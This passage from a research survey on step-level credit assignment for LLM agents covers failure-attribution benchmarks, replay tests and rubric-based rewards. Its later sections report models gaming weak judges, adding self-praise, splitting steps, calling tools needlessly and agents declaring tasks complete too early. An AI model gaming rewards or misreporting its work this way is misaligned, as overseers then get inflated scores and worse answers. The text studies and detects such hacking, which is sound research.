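In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, an early benchmark for finding the step that caused a failure. They built it from 184 failures of multi-agent LLM systems and defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. The best method they tried identified the right step 14.2% of the time. People also found the task hard. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of them.

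Such figures vary greatly with the benchmark. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports that on Who&When, GPT-4.1 found the right step in 3.4% of failures of a hand-built system and 22–30% of failures of automatically generated systems. On part of a later benchmark, Who&When Pro, the same model found the right step in 58.8% of failures.

Who&When Pro avoids human labels by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then fails, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested three models on 311 of these runs, all from a text game and 30 steps long. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 57.2% and o3 scored 56.3%, about the same as GPT-4.1.

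However, inserted errors leave clues in the text. A simple word-based classifier that read each step without seeing the task or the rest of the run found the error in all 311. Models fine-tuned on the labels also scored at least 99.7%, but they relied on the agent's written reasoning stopping after the inserted error. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the fine-tuned models lost 31 to 99 points. The three general models lost much less from such changes, but removing the agent's reasoning lowered their scores by 42 to 46 points. A judge that assigns credit may therefore depend heavily on how the agent describes its own work.

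Natural failures are a better test. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty turn in 54.5% of 55 natural failures from another benchmark, AFTraj. A classifier that read one turn at a time found it in 20.0%. The two models must have been doing more than spotting suspicious wording, but they still missed the faulty turn in almost half the cases.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, searched 596 failed customer-service runs for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. Only 66 runs contained such a change. In most of the others, the agent gave up or handed the task to a person while success was still possible.

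By convention, the label for such an omission goes near the end of the run. Always naming the last step was therefore right 67–96% of the time in Naagarajan and Streif's tests, but it did little better than chance on failures with a confirmed decisive step. DRACO also needs a convention for omissions, and any step it chooses will be one where the agent did nothing that made success impossible.

### Rerunning from a changed step

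A counterfactual test, which needs no labels, restores the environment to its state before a chosen step, changes that step, lets the agent continue and checks whether the result changes.

Canale and Soulis (2026) used this method in *ReplayRCA* to compare 13 recent models. They collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, by agents doing simulated back-office work such as refunds and product recalls. Each model read a failed run, chose a step and proposed one replacement action. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and, as a control, five times from its own original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

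The control matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second try even when nothing is changed. Replaying the original action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. *CausalFlow* (2026) reports that for 68–84% of the steps it flagged, at least one proposed change made the run succeed. According to Canale and Soulis, neither this paper nor the others they reviewed on replay methods reports such a control, so luck may account for some of those successes.

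The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, and the lowest-scoring model raised it by 32.3. But with only 62 failures, no difference between two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, and some failures combine several independent mistakes that one action can't fix.

Agreement between models was a poor substitute for the test. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, on 87% of failures, but ranked eighth at repairing them. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time. This inconsistency matters for DRACO, where the credit for a typical step depends on a single citation.

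### A repair is not the same as a cause

Canale and Soulis stress that the step where a run can be repaired may not be the step where it went wrong. In the misread-budget example, changing either the search or the booking could save the run.

Suppose the agent misreads the budget in a quarter of its attempts. It succeeds 80% of the time when it reads the budget correctly and 10% of the time when it misreads it, because it sometimes books a cheap flight by chance. Its chance of success at the start of an attempt is then 62.5%.

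| Agent's action | Success after it | Success after a corrected action | Gain from correction | Success before the action | Change caused by the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the budget | 10% | 80% | +70 points | 62.5% | −52.5 points |
| Books the expensive flight | 0% | 100% | +100 points | 10% | −10 points |

The booking matters more when steps are ranked by the gain from correction, but the agent had already lost most of its chance of success before it made the booking. Reinforcement learning needs the last column, because an advantage should measure whether an action did better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour in the same situation. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) comes closer to this by drawing a new action from the agent's own policy and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

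Zhang argues that a claim about credit has to specify the alternative action and how the run continues afterwards. If a test restores the same state and changes only the action, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the effect defined this way. Feeding the earlier text back into the model isn't enough, because that doesn't restore the database or any other hidden state.

Zhang also proves that a text log may not show whether an action helped or hurt. For example, an agent might sometimes reload a page before booking, depending on something the log doesn't record, and always succeed. Perhaps reloading was necessary whenever the agent did it and would have been harmless the rest of the time. Or perhaps it was never necessary and would have ruined the bookings where the agent didn't do it. Both explanations fit the log, so a judge that only reads rollouts has to fill the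 gap with general knowledge.

Better evidence takes a lot of computing. Testing every step of a 66-step run with Canale and Soulis's ten continuations per step would take 660 continuations, or about as much work as 330 complete runs. Even then, the standard error for one step could be as high as 32 percentage points, and reducing it to 10 points could take 100 continuations per step.

Checking every training rollout this way would take far too much compute, but a spot check would be feasible. Testing 100 of a judge's citations with ten continuations each would take 1,000 partial runs, whereas DRACO's training generated 9,600 complete ones. The test requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which rules out live websites and emails to real people.

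### When the average prefers an unfinished task

Even when credit reaches exactly the right steps, it can train the wrong behaviour if the components don't add up to the task. Suppose policy X always passes two of the three flight criteria, while policy Y passes all three half the time and none otherwise. X averages 0.67 across the components and Y averages 0.5, so X scores higher even though only Y ever completes the task.

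GRPO reinforces this preference. In a group with two rollouts from X and two from Y, one a success and one a failure, the rewards are 2/3, 2/3, 1 and 0. The advantages are +0.23 for each X rollout, +1.15 for Y's success and −1.61 for its failure. The advantages of Y's two rollouts sum to a negative number, so if the model chooses between the two approaches at the start, training shifts it towards X. DRACO can't correct this, because it moves advantage between the steps of a rollout without changing the rollout's total.

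For some tasks, a limited agent may be better than an unreliable one. For example, a research report that meets two of three criteria may still be useful. Rewarding each criterion separately becomes a problem when meeting some of the criteria is worth little unless the agent meets all of them.

One remedy is to keep the outcome reward dominant. Suppose a success earns 1 and the fraction of criteria passed earns a further $c$ times its value. If Y succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise passes nothing, its expected reward is $p(1+c)$, while X earns $2c/3$. The reward then favours Y when

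$$p > \frac{2c}{3(1+c)}$$

Y has to succeed more than 22% of the time with $c = 0.5$, as in ProCredit, but only about 6% of the time with $c = 0.1$.

GRPO's normalisation can undo this remedy. If no rollout in a group succeeds, every reward is $c$ times a fraction, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $c$. Training then pushes towards partial success just as hard however small $c$ is. If Y succeeds 5% of the time, even a group of eight Y rollouts contains no success about two-thirds of the time. Leaving out the division avoids this.

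Thresholds are stricter, since a version of X that always gets the email wrong earns nothing if any reward requires a correct email. But requiring every criterion brings back the all-or-nothing reward and its lack of signal from failures. Zhang describes a compromise called PURE, which values a point in a chain of reasoning by the worst step still to come instead of the sum of the steps, so good steps can't make up for a bad one. Applied to components, this rule would give X a score of 0 and Y an average of 0.5. With pass-or-fail criteria, it is the same as all-or-nothing, but with graded scores it would still reward improvement in the weakest component.

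Dependencies between items, like the prerequisites in CM2, help only if the missing item comes early. Suppose the price counts only if the flight is right, and the email counts only if the flight and price are both right. If X always books a cheap flight to the wrong city and sends a correct confirmation, these dependencies reduce its score from 2/3 to 0. If X books the right flight within budget but always gets the email wrong, it still scores 2/3.

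### Components that overlap or move together

The total also depends on how the rubric divides the task. If the rubric lists both "within budget" and "costs no more than $300", the price counts twice. A's reward rises from 2/3 to 3/4 and C's falls from 1/3 to 1/4, although neither agent did anything differently. DRACO's judge merges such criteria for this reason.

Correlated components are harder to deal with. Finding the right flight and sending a correct email are different achievements, but rollouts that manage one may tend to manage the other. Merging them would lose information. Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, ask how much training loses by normalising such components separately instead of normalising their sum. Their reward decomposition theorem bounds the loss by

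$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2G}\sum_{k<k'} w_k w_{k'}\,\big|\mathrm{Cov}(R_k, R_{k'})\big| \;+\; \frac{K-1}{G}\,\sigma_{\text{norm}}^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of components, $G$ is the group size, and $w_k$ and $R_k$ are the weight and reward of component $k$. The first term grows with the covariance between components. In the second term, $\sigma_{\text{norm}}^2$ is the largest variance of the difference between a component's advantage and the advantage from the total reward. For the flight group with equal weights of 1/3, the terms are about 0.03 and 0.23, so most of the bound comes from normalising each component separately.

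In a simulated test with two components, separate optimisation achieved 83% of the joint objective when the components conflicted and 99.8% when they were most closely aligned. Conflict plausibly makes separate optimisation worse, but the test doesn't fit the theory well. Adams and colleagues define alignment as the weighted covariance divided by the variance of the total reward. With two components, that ratio can't exceed 0.25, because the variance of the total is always at least four times the weighted covariance, yet they report alignments of up to 0.9.

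The bound also shrinks to zero as the group grows, which is hard to accept as a general result. Suppose rollouts pass one component 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1, so normalising the components separately gives the rare one about five times as much relative weight. Even in a large group, a change that raised the rare pass rate by one percentage point and lowered the common one by three would then count as an improvement, although the total reward would fall.

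The theorem compares two ways of optimizing the same weighted sum. Even a correct bound would therefore not help with X and Y, where the sum itself is the problem.

### Dividing a result with Shapley values

When steps depend on one another, there are several ways to divide a result among them. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives each step the average of what it adds across every order in which the steps could join. According to Zhang, it is the only division whose shares add up to the total, that gives equal contributors equal credit, and that gives nothing to a step that never contributes.

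Suppose the reward is 1/3 for a good search with or without a good email, 2/3 for a good search and booking, and 1 when all three steps are good. Without a good search, the reward is 0. If we add the steps in the order booking, search, email, the booking adds 0, the search adds 2/3 and the email adds 1/3. The last column below gives each step's average contribution over all six orders.

| Step | Progress when it happened | Loss if removed | Shapley value |
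|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Booking | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Email | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Total | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Progress-based credit gives the three steps equal shares, although the other two are worthless without the search. Measuring the loss from removing each step in turn reflects this dependence, but the losses add up to twice the reward. The Shapley value also reflects the dependence, and its shares add up to the reward.

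An exact calculation needs the result for every combination of steps, $2^n$ of them for $n$ steps. The flight task has 8 combinations, but a 20-step task has over a million, and each combination may need several reruns. Sampling 100 orders of 20 steps would still take about 2,000 reruns. Zhang describes SCAR, which uses such approximations for segments of reasoning, and *Causal Agent Replay* includes a Shapley estimator for interacting steps.

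The credit an agent's step receives also depends on what replaces the step when it is removed. For example, replacing a search with a random one gives different values from leaving it out. Some combinations of steps hardly make sense, such as a good confirmation email for a booking that never happened. Because the values add up to the reward they divide, they can't correct a reward that ranks outcomes wrongly.

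### Working backward from an outcome vector

Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, propose a way to divide credit that takes less computation, but they don't test it. In their experiments, a language model called the coach separately scores each action taken by several cooperating agents. If one agent can't find a file, the coach attributes the failure to the earlier agent that should have produced the file. The scores measure how good each action was, but not how much it affected the final result.

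Their proposal adds a backward pass. It starts with the outcome as a vector, with a separate entry for each measure. The coach decides how much of the outcome the last step explains, then passes the unexplained part to the step before, and so on to the beginning. If $\Delta_t$ is the contribution of step $t$, the contributions should approximately satisfy

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \approx v(R_T)$$

where $R_T$ is the outcome vector and $v$ turns it into a single number. The prompt can ask the coach to respect this constraint, or the training code can rescale the contributions afterwards. The reward for a step is a weighted sum of $\Delta_t$ and a score that the coach gave without knowing the outcome.

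Suppose that in the run with the misread budget, the agent found the right flight and sent a correct email. If each pass counts as +1/3 and each fail as −1/3, the total is +1/3. The email step gets +1/3. The coach gives the booking 0 because the agent followed the budget it had noted, and passes the failure back to the search. The search gets +1/3 for the right flight and −1/3 for the budget, for a total of 0. The contributions add up correctly and the blame reaches the right step, but it cancels that step's credit for finding the flight.

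This needs only one backward call per step, far fewer than the Shapley value requires, but it considers the steps in only one order. If the coach wrongly attributes the failed price criterion entirely to the expensive booking, the search receives no blame. The sum constraint wouldn't reveal the mistake because, like ARCO's loss, it fixes only the total.

The "subtraction" is also less exact than the formula. Li and colleagues explain that in practice the coach would describe in words what each step contributed and what remains unexplained. Someone still has to choose $v$, too. If $v$ is the average of the criteria, the contributions will favour X over Y, however well the coach divides them.

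## When component scores become targets to be gamed

An agent trained on component scores may learn to raise the scores without doing the task any better, or even while doing it worse. This is called reward hacking. One cause is judge error, such as passing an email that lacks the confirmation number. Another is an omission in the rubric. If no criterion covers layovers, the agent can book a flight with a 14-hour layover without losing reward, even if the judge applies every criterion carefully.

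### New passes that a stronger panel rejects

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two causes separately at Scale AI. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. In each field, they ran the training once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) scoring answers against a rubric and once with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers on the same criteria, but its grades did not affect the reward. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

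Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers the criteria that the model has only just begun to pass:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new passes that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new passes}}$$

A pass is new if the training judge marked the same criterion as failed on the same question at the previous checkpoint, 25 training iterations earlier. Each pass counts according to its criterion's weight in the rubric. If a model gains 20 equally weighted new passes and the panel unanimously rejects 8, the rate is 40%.

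With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate with the weak judge in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can rise even if the number of false passes stays constant, because false passes make up a larger share of new passes as a model runs out of real improvements. The rewards are clearer evidence of hacking, because the weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

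Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false passes into three groups. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion, like an email that goes to the right address but lacks the confirmation number. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. In 29%, it accepted a loose match, such as a general remark about refunds in place of the airline's policy. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

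The judge's most common specific error, at 33%, was passing a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. The judge's instructions already required every part to be met, so clearer instructions may not help much. Splitting such criteria in two should help more, although it requires more verdicts.

### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

Even when trained with the strong judge, the model exploited the rubric's omissions. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

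Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. In their rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria for including something, and only 8.6% to criteria for being correct or avoiding something. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria met fell slightly. They describe this evidence as correlational.

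*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criterion scores. It tested how edits to medical answers changed the reward before any training. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. In this case, high scores on minor components could make up for failure on an essential one.

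After a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on the sum of its rubric criteria scores, its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the same rubric criteria, without rewording them, so that a group counted only if all its criteria passed raised the physician-criteria score to 34.9. Making the answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1.

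Changing the aggregation recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. The full method, which also voids a whole group under certain conditions, such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8. That is still far below the untrained model, so omissions may well account for much of the remaining loss.

### Planting a flaw to see when training finds it

In an ordinary training run, it is hard to tell when hacking starts because nobody knows all of the judge's flaws. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created known flaws by adding 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a certain format. They tested each feature on instruction following and on health questions with a 4-billion-parameter model.

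Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations. Wang and colleagues dated its start to the first step when the bonus had noticeably inflated the average reward and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers. The start ranged from step 68 for blessings in health answers to step 478 for self-praise in instruction following. Hacking generally started sooner for features that were more common in good answers early in training. With the self-praise bonus, the model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a planted flaw raised it to 47.4.

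They also built an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs. It sees the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the planted feature. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses at a shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is and narrows down when it began. It detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 training steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined one training step at a time missed three of the six. Self-praise may look harmless in a single answer and be easier to notice when it spreads across thousands. The comparison covered only runs that contained hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

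Judges have many flaws, and training may exploit only some of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict which flaw will be exploited first by multiplying how often the model produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. They taught a small model 14 useless answers, including a lone opening bracket, then trained it on mathematics problems. In all 12 main runs with hacking, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The pattern the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those runs.

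Hacking occurred only on hard problems, where a trick that passes is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so GRPO gives it a very large advantage. Decomposed feedback should also help most on hard tasks, so training may reinforce cheating most strongly on the tasks where agents most need the extra signal.

### Stronger judges and randomly dropped criteria

A stronger judge is the most direct way to reduce judge error. In the Scale AI experiments, it also reduced the decline in overall quality, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But strong judges are expensive to run on every rollout, and they don't supply missing criteria.

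*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cheap judge but randomly removes a fraction of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step, leaving at least three. All rollouts of a task lose the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is removed.

Before GRPO's normalisation, dropping a fraction $f$ of the criteria only scales the average advantage by $1-f$. On average, the incentive to exploit a criterion therefore remains, but the signal is noisier, especially for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works. It also suggests that dropout should slow hacking rather than stop it.

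Their results fit that. The table gives scores from a stronger judge for an 8-billion-parameter model on benchmarks not used in training:

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

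Dropout helped mainly by reducing the decline after the peak. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given a better science model (67.5) than continuing with dropout (57.4). Finding the peak normally takes a stronger judge, which here cost 20 times as much per token. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score.

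Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Repeated requirements also weaken the method, because if two criteria express the same requirement and each is dropped half the time, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results at every model size. Giving more weight to criteria on which rollouts differed made hacking worse, with a late medical score of 27.0. DRACO also concentrates on criteria that some rollouts fail, but it writes new criteria for every group, which should make it harder to exploit the same one repeatedly.

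Dropout could conflict with step-level credit. If it removed the email criterion from the flight group, rollout A would pass both remaining criteria and have an advantage of +0.90. DRACO gives an uncited step the average quality of the cited ones, so A's wrong email would also get +0.90 instead of the 0 it gets with the full rubric. A combined method would need to leave such steps out of the update.

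### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method for finding a rubric's omissions before a model learns to exploit them in training. One model plays several roles. As the attacker, it writes an answer that should pass every criterion but has a serious defect, such as correctly naming Paris as the capital of France but placing it in Asia. A separate model grades the answer against the rubric, and a quality judge confirms the defect. A repair agent then revises the rubric so that the answer fails, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria remain. The process runs for at most seven rounds.

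The repaired rubrics chose the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go, and the average number of criteria hardly grew. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects. Writing answers with deliberate defects matters because a concrete bad answer lets the method check that the omission is real and that the repair works.

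Training on these rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models. The advantage remained when the evaluation controlled for length and formatting, which is indirect evidence of less hacking. A more direct test would track an independent judge's scores throughout training, as the Scale AI and dropout experiments did. The method also can't repair defects that its quality judge can't detect.

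For agents, an attack would need a whole trajectory with real tool results, not just a plausible answer. An attacker could perhaps produce one in a copy of the environment, for example by booking a flight that passes every criterion but has a 14-hour layover.

### Evidence from agents rewarded at every turn

The experiments so far concern single answers. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, provide direct evidence about agents. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers with tools for inspecting and arranging footage. One judge scored every turn, and they added half of the normalised turn score to the ordinary GRPO advantage. The outcome reward came from a different judge, a program or both, depending on the task.

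The turn scores helped at first, but after about 30 of the 50 training updates, they kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent went on calling tools to gather evidence and often ran out of budget before delivering anything.

| Training | Average score, all tasks | Score, longest tasks | Turns per rollout | Rollouts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
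| With turn scores throughout | 0.334 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
| With turn scores phased out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 6.2% |

On the task of choosing shots, using turn scores throughout training lowered the result from 0.657 before training to 0.482. A program computes this result by comparing the selection with the real trailer, so the drop was not a quirk of the outcome judge. Zhao and colleagues got the best overall result by reducing the weight of the turn scores to zero between updates 20 and 30. On the longest tasks, even keeping the turn scores throughout beat outcome-only training, so some hacking may be acceptable where the outcome alone provides very little training signal.

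Other reports of hacked step rewards are less detailed. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports that a system of cooperating models, trained with a reward for each turn, collapsed after about 30 training steps, and attributes the collapse to reward hacking. The presentation agent is a clearer case, because it collected a bonus on every turn by displaying its slides without making any.

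Outcome rewards can be hacked too. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), an agent whose reward depended mainly on its final turn learned to declare tasks complete too early. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that spreading a reward over a whole conversation didn't prevent hacking either.

This evidence shows that agents can hack judged turn scores and outcome rewards. None of the experiments described here measured an exploitation rate for methods like DRACO or RLDS, which trace the components of a finished result back to steps, so we have to infer their effect on hacking from how they work.

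### How step credit could help or hinder gaming

Step-level methods risk giving the agent more places to cheat. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of the items it grades, about the strong judge's rate in the Scale AI experiments, a trajectory with 20 steps and five criteria per step contains five false passes on average. By Lyu and colleagues' reasoning, the most important factor is whether the agent often produces something that the judge reliably accepts, and judging more items creates more opportunities for this.

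Accurate credit assignment also helps an agent learn to exploit the judge faster. When a useless action fools the judge, outcome-only training spreads the resulting reward across every step. If a method instead assigns the reward directly to that action, the agent learns to repeat it sooner. The benefit of precise credit assignment therefore depends on how accurate the judge's scores are.

A judge that evaluates one step at a time may also reward steps that only look sensible. Inspecting one more clip can seem careful on each turn, even if the agent never finishes the trailer. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns of similar behaviour in programming, where an agent could rerun the same test to meet a criterion that requires repeated attempts at a fix. It adds automatic checks that penalise such repetition but never give a positive reward, so the agent can't earn anything by exploiting them.

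Models can also game the number of steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models solving math problems split simple operations into many tiny steps when part of the reward was the average step score. When the method divided the reward by the number of steps, the models wrote whole solutions as one step. Agents have less freedom to change the step count if every step is a real action, but they can still add pointless actions or combine several actions into one block of code.

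Step-level checks may still close some loopholes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a search tool and then guess the answer from memory, and it presents rewards for individual tool-call steps as a remedy. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) is more cautious, describing step rewards as potentially harder to game but also as a new target. A check that the answer uses the search results should be harder to game than a reward for searching, which encourages agents to search without using what they find.

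In principle, the safest design only redistributes a verified total. RLDS divides the environment's reward among subtasks, so generous self-grading can't increase the sum, though this protection is exact only if the subtasks have equal weights. On HotpotQA, equal grades give a rollout a weighted total of 0.25 times its reward. If the model gave a 5 to one subtask with a weight of 0.30 and a 1 to the rest, the total would be 0.30 times the reward, or 20% more. A failed rollout would still get nothing, so this loophole is much smaller than one that rewards failure.

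DRACO also keeps a rollout's total credit fixed, but a judge supplies that total. If the agent fools the judge about the whole rollout, redistribution only changes which steps get the inflated credit. The same applies to RLDS on research reports, where the total reward includes a judge's scores. ProCredit's tests are harder to fool, but an agent could still exploit whatever they don't cover.

### Whether people can check a written target

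Gandhi and colleagues regard written criteria as a safety property because the criteria make the training target "explicit and auditable". They acknowledge that an agent can inherit its judge's biases when there is no independent test to catch them.

Flaws in written criteria are much easier to find than flaws in a neural reward model that produces a single score. Scale AI's researchers could see that 90% of the rubric weight rewarded inclusion, and editing sample answers before training began showed that deleting key advice lowered the score only slightly.

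But the rubric text is only part of what a model can game. The Scale AI experiments used the same rubrics with two judges, and the model learned to exploit one far more than the other. The planted bonus for self-praise wasn't in any rubric. An auditor would also need to know how the method combines the verdicts and divides credit among steps.

Auditing takes more work when rubrics change. In one DRACO training run, the judge gave 60,689 verdicts, and most of the distinct criteria appeared in only one task. That is too much to read closely, but an auditor could check a sample. If 15% of new passes were false, checking 200 random ones would estimate the rate to within about 5 percentage points. To catch omissions, the auditor would also have to review finished tasks without using the rubric, because even perfect grading of the listed criteria doesn't reveal what the rubric leaves out.
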